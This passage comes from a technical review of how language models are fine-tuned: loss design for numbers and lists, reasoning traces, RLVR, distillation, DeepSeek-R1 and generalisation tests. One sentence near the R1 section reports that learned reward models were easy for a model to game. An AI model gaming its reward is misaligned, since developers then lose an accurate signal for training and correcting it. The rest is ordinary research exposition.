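| 3 (mode) | 0.60 | 3.90 | 25.5 |
| 9 (median) | 0.70 | 2.70 | 14.7 |
| 6.9 (mean) | 1.00 | 3.12 | 10.3 |

Each number is best by a different measure. 6.9 is never exactly right, but it has by far the smallest squared error. Greedy decoding approximates the mode, so an SFT model used in the ordinary way answers 3, which is sensible only if a near miss is worth nothing. A competent model given the ledger and asked to count overdue invoices puts nearly all the probability on one value, so the mode, median and mean coincide.

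Cross-entropy can still learn the whole distribution, so the summary can be chosen later. Song and Bahri (2025) studied this systematically in *Decoding-based Regression* (regression means predicting a quantity). They attached a small Transformer to a network that reads the input, and trained it with cross-entropy to write the number as a sequence of tokens. With binary digits, the first token identifies which half of the range contains the number, the second identifies which quarter, and so on. Three decimal digits can separate 1,000 bins with a vocabulary of ten tokens. To get a prediction, one samples several numbers and takes their mean or median.

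Finer digits cost data. For K binary digits and N training examples, Song and Bahri derive the expected squared error of the learned probability density, where f is the true density and f′ its slope:

error ≈ (2^(−2K) / 12) × ∫ f′(y)² dy + 2^K / N

Adding a digit shrinks the first term because narrower bins follow the curve more closely, but it doubles the second because the same examples are spread across twice as many bins. In a simulation with 16,384 examples, the best length was about five digits. With only about 1,000 examples and long sequences, the Transformer did better than the formula predicts, which suggests that it had learned a smooth curve and fit less of the noise.

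So a model can learn from data that 99 is close to 100, even though the loss doesn't encode this. On most tasks from real tabular datasets with up to 10,000 training examples, the token-writing method beat an ordinary regression output, which gives a single number and is trained on squared error. The main practical risk is outliers. One wrong exponent token can make a sensible prediction enormous, which badly distorts the mean of the samples but barely changes the median.

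#### Putting distance into the loss

Regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT) builds numerical distance into supervised training. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, describe it for models that grade a text from 1 to 5. The prediction is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the model's probabilities, and the loss is the squared distance to the label:

prediction = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 5 × p(5)

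loss = (prediction − label)²

If the label is 1 and the model gives 10% to a wrong score, cross-entropy is 0.105 whichever score that is. With RAFT, putting that 10% on "2" gives a prediction of 1.1 and a loss of 0.01, while putting it on "5" gives a prediction of 1.4 and a loss of 0.16. RAFT does this without sampling, so it is still supervised learning on the same labels.

Chiang and colleagues compared the two losses using Mistral-7B and about 100,000 graded responses. Averaged over four test sets, the correlation with the reference scores was 0.488 for cross-entropy and 0.623 for RAFT. Some of the gain may come from how the scores were produced rather than from the loss, because the RAFT model output its weighted average while the cross-entropy model output a single decoded score. Only the average of a RAFT model's distribution can be trusted, because a model that splits its probability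 evenly between 1 and 5 has a loss of zero when the label is 3.

#### Rewarding the finished number

A reward can be based on the complete number, regardless of which tokens make it up. Chen and colleagues' method, GenRe2, starts from a model trained with cross-entropy, samples 16 numbers for each input, and rewards each with its negative squared error, so a prediction of 101 for a target of 100 gets a much higher reward than a prediction of 200. They tried two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and ReMax. ReMax compares each sample's reward with that of the model's greedy answer. The table shows root mean squared error (RMSE), averaged over 100 tabular tasks, with 128 samples for each prediction.

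| Training | Error using the median of the samples | Error using their mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 0.548 | 0.533 |
| Cross-entropy, then a penalty for distant digits | 0.548 | 0.531 |
| Cross-entropy, then GenRe2 with GRPO | 0.532 | 0.527 |
| Cross-entropy, then GenRe2 with ReMax | 0.519 | 0.515 |

ReMax cuts the error by 5.4% in the median column and by 3.3% in the mean column. The mean column is the better comparison because RMSE is based on squared error, for which the mean is the right summary. Switching the cross-entropy model from median to mean, with no further training, achieves more than half of the improvement that ReMax makes in the median column.

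GRPO was also sensitive to how the numbers were written. These models wrote binary digits, and when Chen and colleagues switched to decimal digits, GRPO did worse than the cross-entropy model it started from. They traced the problem to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which also brings its updates closer to SFT's on right-or-wrong tasks. Removing the division recovered most of the lost performance.

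For a pretrained model fine-tuned to predict how much memory a program uses, GenRe2 raised the rank correlation (how well the predictions put programs in order) from 0.935 to 0.967, while further cross-entropy training lowered it to 0.913. For the running time of graphics-chip programs, GenRe2 raised it from 0.536 to 0.598. However, the predictions were poor estimates of the actual quantities. On running time, even the best model was no better in squared error than always guessing the average.

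Squared-error rewards have the side effect of making a model's outputs less varied. In the payment example, the expected reward is highest if every sample is 6.9, so the reward pushes the model to repeat that number instead of sampling 3, 9 and 10. GenRe2 cut the entropy of the outputs, a measure of their variety, by more than half on the dataset where the researchers tracked it. A developer can then learn less from the samples about how sure the model is.

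Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, address this with a reward for the whole group of samples. If the K samples are p₁ to p_K and the label is y, the group's score is

score = −(average of |pₖ − y|) + ½ × (average of |pₖ − pₗ| over all pairs, counting each sample paired with itself)

The first term favours samples near the label, and the second favours spread. Each sample's reward is the group's score minus the score the group would have without it. Suppose the label is 5 and the samples are 3, 4 and 8. The group scores −0.89. Without the 8 it would score −1.25, so the 8 gets +0.36, the same as the 4. The 3 gets only +0.11, because the 4 is already on the same side of the label. A squared-error reward would rank the 8 last, because it is farthest from 5.

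Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on two code tasks and three chemistry tasks. Four of the five appear below.

| Task and measure | SFT | Squared-error reward | Distribution-aware reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running time of graphics-chip programs, rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Memory use of Python programs, rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
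| Hydration energy of molecules, RMSE (lower is better) | 2.755 | 2.561 | 2.360 |
| Lipophilicity of molecules, RMSE (lower is better) | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.776 |

On the fifth task, solubility, the three methods were within about 1% of each other, but their uncertainty estimates differed much more. Each method produced ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After the same statistical correction for every method, the actual rate was off by an average of 15 percentage points for SFT, 42 for the squared-error reward and 3 for the new reward.

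The squared-error column shows that reinforcement learning by itself did little for this model. It was level with SFT or slightly behind on three of the four tasks in the table. The improvement came from a reward that matched what the researchers wanted from the predictions. A specialised chemistry model that reads three-dimensional structures still beat all the language models comfortably.

Human preferences were again unnecessary for numbers, because each error can be calculated from the label. When near misses earned partial credit, plain SFT with greedy decoding did not make the best use of the labels. The easiest improvement is to average several samples, which requires no training. Changing the loss or reward can improve results further, usually by a few per cent.

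### Lists

The answer to "Which customers have overdue invoices?" might be a list of four names. If the order doesn't matter, 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 different strings are correct, but each training record contains only one of them. A list of k items has k! correct strings, which is over 3.6 million for ten items.

Suppose the labellers wrote the names in random order. Even a model that knows exactly which four customers owe money can't predict which name a labeller put first. The best it can do is to give each of the four a probability of ¼, then each of the remaining three ⅓, then ½, then 1. Its average loss is

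ln 4 + ln 3 + ln 2 + ln 1 = ln 24 ≈ 3.18

No model can get its average loss below 3.18 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit), so a developer watching the loss might conclude that training had failed even when every list the model writes is perfect. For ten items, the minimum is 15.1 nats.

Random order can also cause real mistakes, as labels in mixed formats can. If a model is choosing the first name in a list of ten, and it gives each of the ten correct names a probability of 9% and one wrong name 10%, greedy decoding picks the wrong name.

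Sorting the labels avoids this and brings the floor back to zero, since each position then has one right item. Alphabetical order is easy for a program to apply, but the model must find all the names and work out which comes first before it can write any of them. For information taken from a document, order of appearance is probably easier for the model, because it can go through the ledger from top to bottom and write each name as it reaches it. With any fixed order, a skipped item tends to stay skipped, because a model trained on sorted lists has learned not to go back for the second name after writing the third.

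If the possible items are known in advance, a developer can avoid the problem by asking a yes-or-no question about each one. With 40 customers, that makes 40 category tasks, and everything about categories applies to each one.

The other option is to score the finished list as a set. For sets,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + wrong items + missing items)

If the right names are A, B, C and D, then the answer A, B, C, E has three correct names, one wrong name and one missing name, and scores 0.75. The answer A, B scores 0.67. All 24 orderings of the correct names score 1. A developer can use this score as a reward in reinforcement learning, provided the program removes duplicates before scoring, and the model then isn't penalized for writing the names in an unexpected order. Partial credit also makes GRPO less likely to stall. A model that finds each of ten items independently with 90% probability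 gets the whole list right only 35% of the time, and a reward given only for perfect lists doesn't distinguish a list missing one item from a list missing six.

As with numbers, the best list depends on the measure. Suppose four invoices each have a 40% chance of being in dispute, independently. The most probable list of disputed invoices is the empty one, which has a 13% chance of being exactly right, while a list of all four has a chance of under 3%. But the full list has an expected F1 of 0.53, against 0.13 for the empty list (if an empty answer scores 1 when nothing is in dispute). A model trained for exact matches and a model trained for F1 should therefore give different answers.

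Human preference plays a small part in choosing that standard. F1 treats a missing invoice and a spurious one as equally bad. An accounts department that would much rather check an extra invoice than overlook one should weight missing items more heavily, which takes one number in the formula rather than thousands of comparisons. Plain SFT on lists in random order makes poor use of the labels. SFT on sorted lists should be good enough for short lists that are fully determined by the input, and a set-level reward seems worth the extra work when lists are long or partly uncertain. These conclusions come from arithmetic, not from an experiment comparing the methods, so a developer should test both sorted-list SFT and a set-level reward.

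### When the label is itself a judgement

In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, every trained model scored between 56% and 62% accuracy when sorting movie reviews into five grades, while accuracy on news topics reached 98%. This is probably because the border between "negative" and "very negative" depends on the reader. The sentence alone doesn't determine the grade, even though the task looks exact because the dataset gives each sentence one label.

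Document types can have the same problem. Jungo and Fischer found cases where the model's reasoning and its chosen category both made sense but the official label was wrong. They note that some categories in the archive overlap, which made it hard for the annotators to choose between them.

"Is this meme propaganda?" may have no settled answer, but a developer can make the question exact by asking what most annotators would say after reading a given guideline. A majority vote among enough annotators answers that question, and SFT on the resulting label is reasonable as long as the developer remembers which question the model is answering. The majority label leaves out the minority's answers, which may be the ones to listen to if the dissenters share something relevant, such as knowing the dialect in which the meme is written. Training on every annotator's label keeps those answers, because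 SFT learns the proportion of annotators who gave each one.

Measuring agreement beforehand shows how exact a task is. Kmainasi and colleagues used language models to mark which of 23 propaganda techniques each Arabic meme used, and checked about 150 memes against human annotators. Agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is fairly high, but careful judges still differ on many memes.

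Agreement between a model's samples can also be a misleading signal. In a later stage of the same work, the model trained on unlabelled memes and was rewarded whenever its answer matched the majority of its own samples. Macro-F1 on the Arabic memes rose from 0.597 to 0.612. On the English memes, the share of hateful memes that the model detected fell from 72.9% to 64.4%, because the model already favoured "not hateful" and the majority vote reinforced that bias.

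The case that comparisons add information is strongest when the labels are scores. Suppose two annotators grade customer replies from 1 to 5, and one is stricter. The strict annotator would give a dull reply 2 and a good one 3, while the lenient annotator would give them 3 and 4. If the strict annotator grades only the good reply and the lenient one grades only the dull reply, both replies are labeled 3, and the dataset records no difference between them. Either annotator would have picked the good reply if shown both. The argument's fourth premise, that comparisons add nothing to labels, therefore fails here even though each reply has a numerical label. A developer could repair the scores by having both annotators grade a shared set of replies and correcting for strictness, but annotators may find it easier to judge which reply is better.

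## Is the final answer enough when it must be worked out in steps?

Suppose the accounts department charges 1.5% interest for every full month that an invoice is late. "How much does Ms Ortiz owe today?" then has one right answer, say £4,316.20, which anyone with the ledger and a calculator can record as a label. But hardly anyone could give that number without first working out the interest on each invoice, and a language model that has to begin its answer with the digit "4" has the same difficulty. Most mathematics problems and many programming tasks also have exact answers whose labels leave out the steps needed to reach them.

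A model can write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Each token of the trace becomes input for the tokens after it, so the model can write down the interest on one invoice and then move on to the next. But many traces are possible, and a label that gives only the final answer doesn't show which one to write.

### What a bare answer trains

Call the question x, a trace z and the correct answer y. The model's chance of being right is a sum over every trace it could write:

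P(correct) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Each term is the chance that the model writes that trace times the chance that it then gives the right answer. To keep the sum short, suppose the model has only three ways of approaching Ms Ortiz's account.

| Approach | Chance of taking it | Chance of a right answer afterwards | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interest on each invoice, then a total | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
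| One month's interest on the whole balance | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| A rough estimate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.23, and nearly all of it comes from the invoice-by-invoice approach.

SFT on the bare label trains the model to write "£4,316.20" straight after the question. This corresponds to the only term in the formula with an empty trace. The loss includes none of the three approaches, so training does nothing to make the good one more likely, and a model that fits such labels well stops writing traces. This is probably why Kwiatkowski and colleagues' Llama model got slightly worse at competition problems after SFT on bare answers.

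Maximising the whole sum would fix this, but nobody can compute it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible traces of 200 tokens. The gradient of its logarithm does have a useful form:

∇ log P(correct) = Σ_z P(z | x, y) × ∇ log [P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)]

The part in square brackets is the probability of a complete solution, trace and answer together, so each term is an ordinary SFT update on one full solution. The weight P(z | x, y) is the share of correct answers reached through that trace, which is 0.19 / 0.23, or 83%, for the invoice-by-invoice approach. SFT therefore works well for training reasoning if someone can supply full solutions in roughly these proportions.

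### Where the steps can come from

People can write out the steps. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, includes a worked solution for each problem, and standard SFT can train on these solutions. But writing solutions is slow, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that human solutions are imperfect targets because people often leave out the checking and rethinking that would help a model.

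A stronger model, called the teacher, can also write the worked solutions, which researchers call distillation. The developer gives the teacher the problems, can discard any solution whose answer doesn't match the label, and runs SFT on the rest to train the student model. This is cheap if a suitable teacher exists. However, how good the student becomes depends on how good the teacher is, and training on large amounts of the teacher's output can make the student forget other things it had learned.

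The model can write its own worked solutions. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer samples several solutions to each problem, keeps those whose final answer matches the label, runs SFT on them, and repeats the process with the improved model. Zelikman and colleagues introduced an early version, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in 2022. The kept solutions need no further weighting, because correct samples already occur in the proportions P(z | x, y). In the example, a person supplies only the final answer, £4,316.20. If SFT fits the kept solutions perfectly and each approach stays as reliable as it was, after one round the model will calculate interest invoice by invoice 83% of the time and be right 80% of the time. After a second round, it will be right 94% of the time.

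The filter also keeps some solutions with bad reasoning. In the first round, about one in six of the kept solutions (0.04 of the 0.23) reached the right total by a wrong method or a lucky estimate. SFT trains the model to imitate those too.

RLVR uses the same check as rejection-sampling fine-tuning but samples new solutions after every small update, so training keeps targeting the model's current mistakes. It also trains on the wrong solutions. If two of eight samples are right, GRPO gives each correct solution an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, whereas rejection-sampling fine-tuning in effect gives them weights of 1 and 0.

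Imitation can only raise the probability of a solution directly, which lowers the probability of all the others, including correct ones that the model didn't sample. The negative updates lower the probability of a wrong solution, which leaves more for the alternatives. Jiang and colleagues describe a study in which penalising wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, often matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning.

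*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that standard RLVR still gives every token in a response the same advantage, whether the step is right or wrong. If the model calculates the interest on nine invoices correctly and gets the tenth wrong, training makes all ten calculations less likely.

### An early comparison on school maths

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of these kinds of supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, either by SFT on the human-written solutions or by STaR's loop, starting from a prompt with five worked examples. They call the loop reinforcement learning because a reward for correct answers selects the data. Many people would call it SFT, so whether "SFT is enough" for such tasks depends partly on what counts as SFT.

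The study measured how often the final answer was wrong, for a single greedy answer and for a majority vote over 96 samples. Human annotators also read solutions with correct answers and counted how many contained a wrong step.

| Training | Wrong answers, greedy | Wrong answers, majority vote | Correct answers with a wrong step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, five examples in the prompt | 54.3% | 41.5% | not measured |
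| STaR loop, from final answers | 36.4% | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on human solutions | 41.1% | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| SFT on human solutions, then the loop | 35.0% | 20.2% | 12.1% |

Final-answer labels did almost as well as full solutions with voting, and better with a single answer, although they were one to four tokens long instead of hundreds. The comparison slightly favors the loop, because the researchers picked the best of its five rounds by test error. The reasoning was worse, however. In one solution with the right answer, the model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day". The step-error rates are noisy, and the loop's rate could be anywhere from 8% to 32%, depending on how the annotators' disagreements are counted.

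Training can improve a model's steps without people judging each one. Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be right. A program can produce the labels for this training from the answer key. The predictions agreed with human verdicts on the steps 85% of the time, but with the reward model's own training labels only 77% of the time, perhaps because recognising a correct step is easier than predicting whether the final answer will be right. Using this reward model in training instead of the answer check cut the step-error rate from 12.4% to 5.5%. In both cases, the same reward model chose among the samples. The researchers warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

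Their best system got 12.7% of the answers wrong, using 96 samples per problem. By 2024, Lambert and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model did about as well.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its small relatives

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested answer checking on a much larger scale. To make R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, using GRPO without any SFT. The prompt asked for reasoning and then an answer. A program checked the answer, and the reward gave equal weight to getting it right and to putting the reasoning and answer in the right format. Each step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses.

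R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (71.0% in the paper's first version). DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base with conventional post-training, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero's responses grew much longer during training, and it began to stop, reconsider and try other methods, although nobody had given it demonstrations of this.

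R1-Zero's base model had probably seen worked examples in pretraining. Guo and colleagues write that its training data contained a significant volume of reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. So R1-Zero shows that RLVR can work without an SFT stage, but not that it can work without worked examples.

Smaller models did better when fine-tuned on solutions from R1, the successor to R1-Zero, than when trained directly with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned several models this way and, for comparison, ran reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. Papernotes, a website that summarises research papers, lists these AIME 2024 scores.

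| Starting model | Training | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT on R1's solutions | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on R1's solutions | 55.5% |

SFT beat reinforcement learning by nearly 26 points on the same base model, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces beat a 32-billion-parameter model trained without them. This is the best evidence that imitation can be enough for multi-step problems if the targets include the steps. But the model that produced the traces was trained with reinforcement learning, so distillation still depended on reinforcement learning that someone else had already done.

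Fine-tuning on surprisingly few traces can produce strong results on competition math. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with solutions from a stronger model. It scored 50% on AIME 2024, and 57% when they extended its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, also reached 57%, with 817 carefully chosen examples. Both groups started from instruction-tuned models. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) provides a cleaner test because it uses the Qwen2.5-32B base model. SFT on R1's solutions to 920 old AIME problems did better than direct reinforcement learning.

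A thousand examples probably teach a model to use the mathematics it learned in pretraining, by working at length and checking itself, since so few can hardly teach it the subject. More data helps further, since DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%. Developers have mostly moved towards larger sets, such as the millions of worked solutions behind Olmo 3 Think. A newer approach is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the solution and the teacher gives feedback on each token. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) cites a report from the Qwen team that this reached a frontier maths score with about a tenth of the compute of reinforcement learning.

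### Does RLVR add ability or reliability?

R1-Zero's jump from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that it learned to solve new problems, or that it became consistent on problems it could already solve now and then. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

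If a base model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 2%, its average pass@1 is 3.5% and its average pass@256 is over 99%. If RLVR then raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 increases to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR scored higher than their base models at small k, but the base models overtook them at large k. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the RLVR model could. A distilled model, by contrast, scored higher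 than its base model at every k.

When k is large, a model can solve some problems by guessing, which may inflate the results but doesn't seem to explain them. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces for the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 very hard GSM8K problems at least once, and for 24 of them at least one trace was sound. Programming results followed the same pattern, although a guessed program would have to pass every test.

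Sharpening a model, or making its likely responses even more likely, helps only if its most likely approach is a good one. One reading of these results is that RLVR merely sharpens the model. If so, the reward would hardly matter, because a developer could get the same benefit without an answer key by raising every response's probability to some power α above 1 and rescaling. But in the example of Ms Ortiz's account, sharpening with α = 4 raises the probability of the model's most likely approach, one month's interest on the whole balance, from 50% to 87%, and lowers its chance of a right answer from 23% to 5%.

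*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared sharpening with rewarding correct answers in the same reinforcement learning framework, changing only the reward. When the reward was a response's probability under the original model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model peaked at 63.5% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and then collapsed to 19.6%. With a reward for correct answers, it finished at 66.9%. The collapse happened because each extra token multiplies a response's probability by at most 1, so the most probable responses tend to be short, and the model learned to stop early. On harder competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model did worse when sharpening was applied at the time of answering than with ordinary sampling. Rewarding correct answers also improved this model's pass@k at the values tested, which fits poorly with Yue and colleagues' results.

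The answer key matters, but training with it doesn't necessarily teach the model new skills. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for where RLVR had changed a model's behaviour. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems. Wherever its top choice for the next token differed from the RLVR-trained version's, they used the trained version's choice. The two models' choices differed at about 4% of positions.

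| Who writes the solution | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.0% | 61.6% |
| RLVR model | 19.3% | 61.4% |
| Base model with about 4% of tokens from the RLVR model | 18.4% | 67.5% |

Using a few of the RLVR model's tokens in the base model's output recovered 90% of the improvement, since each one changes everything the base model writes after it. The RLVR model had largely learned which token to choose at particular moments. Making the base model open with "Alright", as the RLVR model always did, recovered about a third of the gain, but inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5%.

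The RLVR model had no advantage over its base model at 256 attempts, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings. The mixture did better than the RLVR model, which suggests that RLVR teaches the model useful choices and separately makes its outputs less varied. The mixture's lead over the base model is less certain because the confidence interval just includes zero. Zhang and colleagues say these results don't prove that RLVR creates solutions the base model couldn't have found.

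Overall, the evidence suggests that training makes models more reliable rather than giving them new abilities, at least for models of up to 32 billion parameters with modest amounts of training. None of these experiments comes near the scale of R1-Zero. The distinction may not matter much to the accounts department, because a model that finds Ms Ortiz's balance once in 256 attempts is useless to someone who doesn't know which total is right.

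### When every attempt fails

The distinction matters a great deal for problems the model rarely or never solves. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 samples contains a correct solution only 1.6% of the time. If it never succeeds, GRPO gets no signal from the problem however long training runs, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning has no correct solutions to train on.

SFT on a few of a teacher's worked solutions can help a model reach correct answers, which reinforcement learning can then reward. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 solutions to each training problem to find the limit of a model's ability. They chose 10 problems it rarely solved and 10 it just failed to solve, ran SFT on a teacher's solutions to those 20, and then ran GRPO on a wider set. They did this three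 times. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary RLVR changed it by −0.5.

Other methods give the model less help. Jiang and colleagues describe several that provide the start of a correct solution and have the model finish it, and one that switches to SFT for the hardest questions. Training on easier problems or giving partial credit can also produce the first successes. Sometimes the model is too weak. Verma tried reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter model that had to fix bugs in whole software repositories. Verma found that training was stable but the model learned nothing, and turned to on-policy distillation.

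### What preferences added to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages. The table shows R1's scores across these stages on AIME and on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a model judges responses to open-ended requests.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on a few thousand readable traces | 59.0% | 50.1% |
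| Reinforcement learning, mainly with answer checks | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| SFT on selected samples and general data | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with answer checks and preference rewards | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The third stage was rejection-sampling fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey. In the last stage, the preference rewards applied only to general requests, and only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. Over that stage, AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and AIME by 1.7. The stage mixed several rewards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the preference rewards, but the model had already gained almost all of its mathematical ability by then. DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, had judged the 66,000 pairs of responses behind the helpfulness reward.

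For reasoning problems, Guo and colleagues found an answer key sufficient and avoided learned reward models, which they had found easy for a model to game. The argument's claim about preferences therefore holds up well for tasks like Ms Ortiz's balance, but its claim about SFT holds only if someone can provide the steps. A developer with a good teacher model can start with SFT on the teacher's traces, while one without a teacher will probably need rejection-sampling fine-tuning or RLVR.

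Preferences still matter if people will read the working. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek rewarded it for the share of words in the target language and accepted slightly lower performance. A program can count the words, but someone had to decide that a more readable solution justified a few more wrong answers.

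## Does supervised fine-tuning memorise where reinforcement learning generalises?

Suppose the accounts department fine-tunes a model on 10,000 questions about late invoices. Every prompt states that interest is 1.5% a month, and every label is correct. The department then raises the rate to 2% and updates the prompt. Each question still has one right answer. But because the rate never varied in training, the model could have fitted every label without using the rate stated in the prompt. If so, it will keep calculating interest at 1.5%.

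The case for labels assumes that new inputs resemble the training inputs, so a failure like this doesn't refute it. But the failure does limit where the argument applies, because rules change. It also matters for choosing a method, since many researchers believe that reinforcement learning handles new rules better than SFT does. The best-known evidence for this belief comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), whose title became its slogan.

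### A card game and a navigation task

Chu and colleagues built GeneralPoints, the card game that Jin and colleagues later used. The model must write an equation that equals 24 using the cards in its hand. The face cards again counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Every test hand included at least one face card, so the model had to calculate with card values that had not appeared in training. Each prompt stated the current rule.

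In the other task, V-IRL, the model navigates real city streets by following written directions. During training, it chose its turns from compass directions such as "northeast", but in the test it had to choose from relative directions such as "slightly left".

Each task had a text version and an image version. For the image versions, the researchers also kept the rules fixed and changed what the model saw. They trained on black suits and tested on red ones, and they trained on routes in New York and tested on 18 routes in nine cities.

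Each experiment began with SFT on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, with equal computation for both. A checker supplied the rewards, so the experiments did not involve human preferences. These are the scores on the changed tasks.

| Test | Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
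| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation by text, new direction words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation by images, new direction words | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation by images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score and SFT lowered every one, but the size of the effects varies a lot. On the new card values, reinforcement learning gained only about three points. The scores for new direction words count single moves, not whole routes, and with images neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes. The test on new cities had only 18 routes, so SFT's decline from 16.7% to 11.1% means it completed two routes instead of three.

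On the original rules, SFT kept up with reinforcement learning except on the card images. Chu and colleagues tried ten more SFT runs with different settings on that task, and none exceeded 30%. They suspect that SFT fitted the many tokens in the equation at the expense of the few that identify the cards. If so, SFT failed to learn the task rather than memorising it.

The two methods also used different training data. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model received feedback from a checker when an answer was wrong and could try again, up to five times in the card game. The SFT targets were expert answers with no mistakes to correct. When the researchers allowed only one attempt, reinforcement learning gained 0.5 points on the new card values, compared with 3 points for five attempts and 6 for ten. Much of the gain therefore seems to depend on practice with feedback. But the lack of feedback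 doesn't explain why SFT made the model worse, because accuracy on the new rule still fell when the researchers ran SFT on transcripts that included errors and the checker's messages.

In Chu and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed SFT first to fix the format of the model's responses. When they applied it directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker couldn't extract an answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without this stage, and Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to the base model. Too much SFT was also a problem. After SFT had pushed a navigation model below 1% on the new direction words, reinforcement learning could not restore the lost ability.

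### Varying the prompts

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse and then looked for its cause. They used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

Their most telling experiment used a deliberately inconsistent test, in which the prompt gave a new rule but the checker scored answers by the old one. A model would fail if it had lost its skill or if it followed the prompt. The Llama model trained on bare answers scored 68% in the card game, nearly the same as its 71% on the original task. In Sokoban, with renamed moves, the two models scored 90% and 93%. They could still solve the problems but were applying the training rule. Jungo and Fischer's document classifier made a similar error when it named familiar categories that the prompt had not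 offered. The explanation fits the Qwen model less well in the card game, where it scored only 1% on the inconsistent test.

If the model learns to ignore the rule because the prompt never changes, varying the rule should help. Lin and colleagues varied the face-card values across training examples, using values such as 7, 8 and 9, and stated the values in each prompt. Separately, they added reasoning traces to the targets. The table gives the Llama model's results in the card game.

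| Training | Original rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT, bare answers, one rule | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| SFT, bare answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% |
| SFT, traces, one rule | 96% | 91% | 86% |
| SFT, traces, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% |

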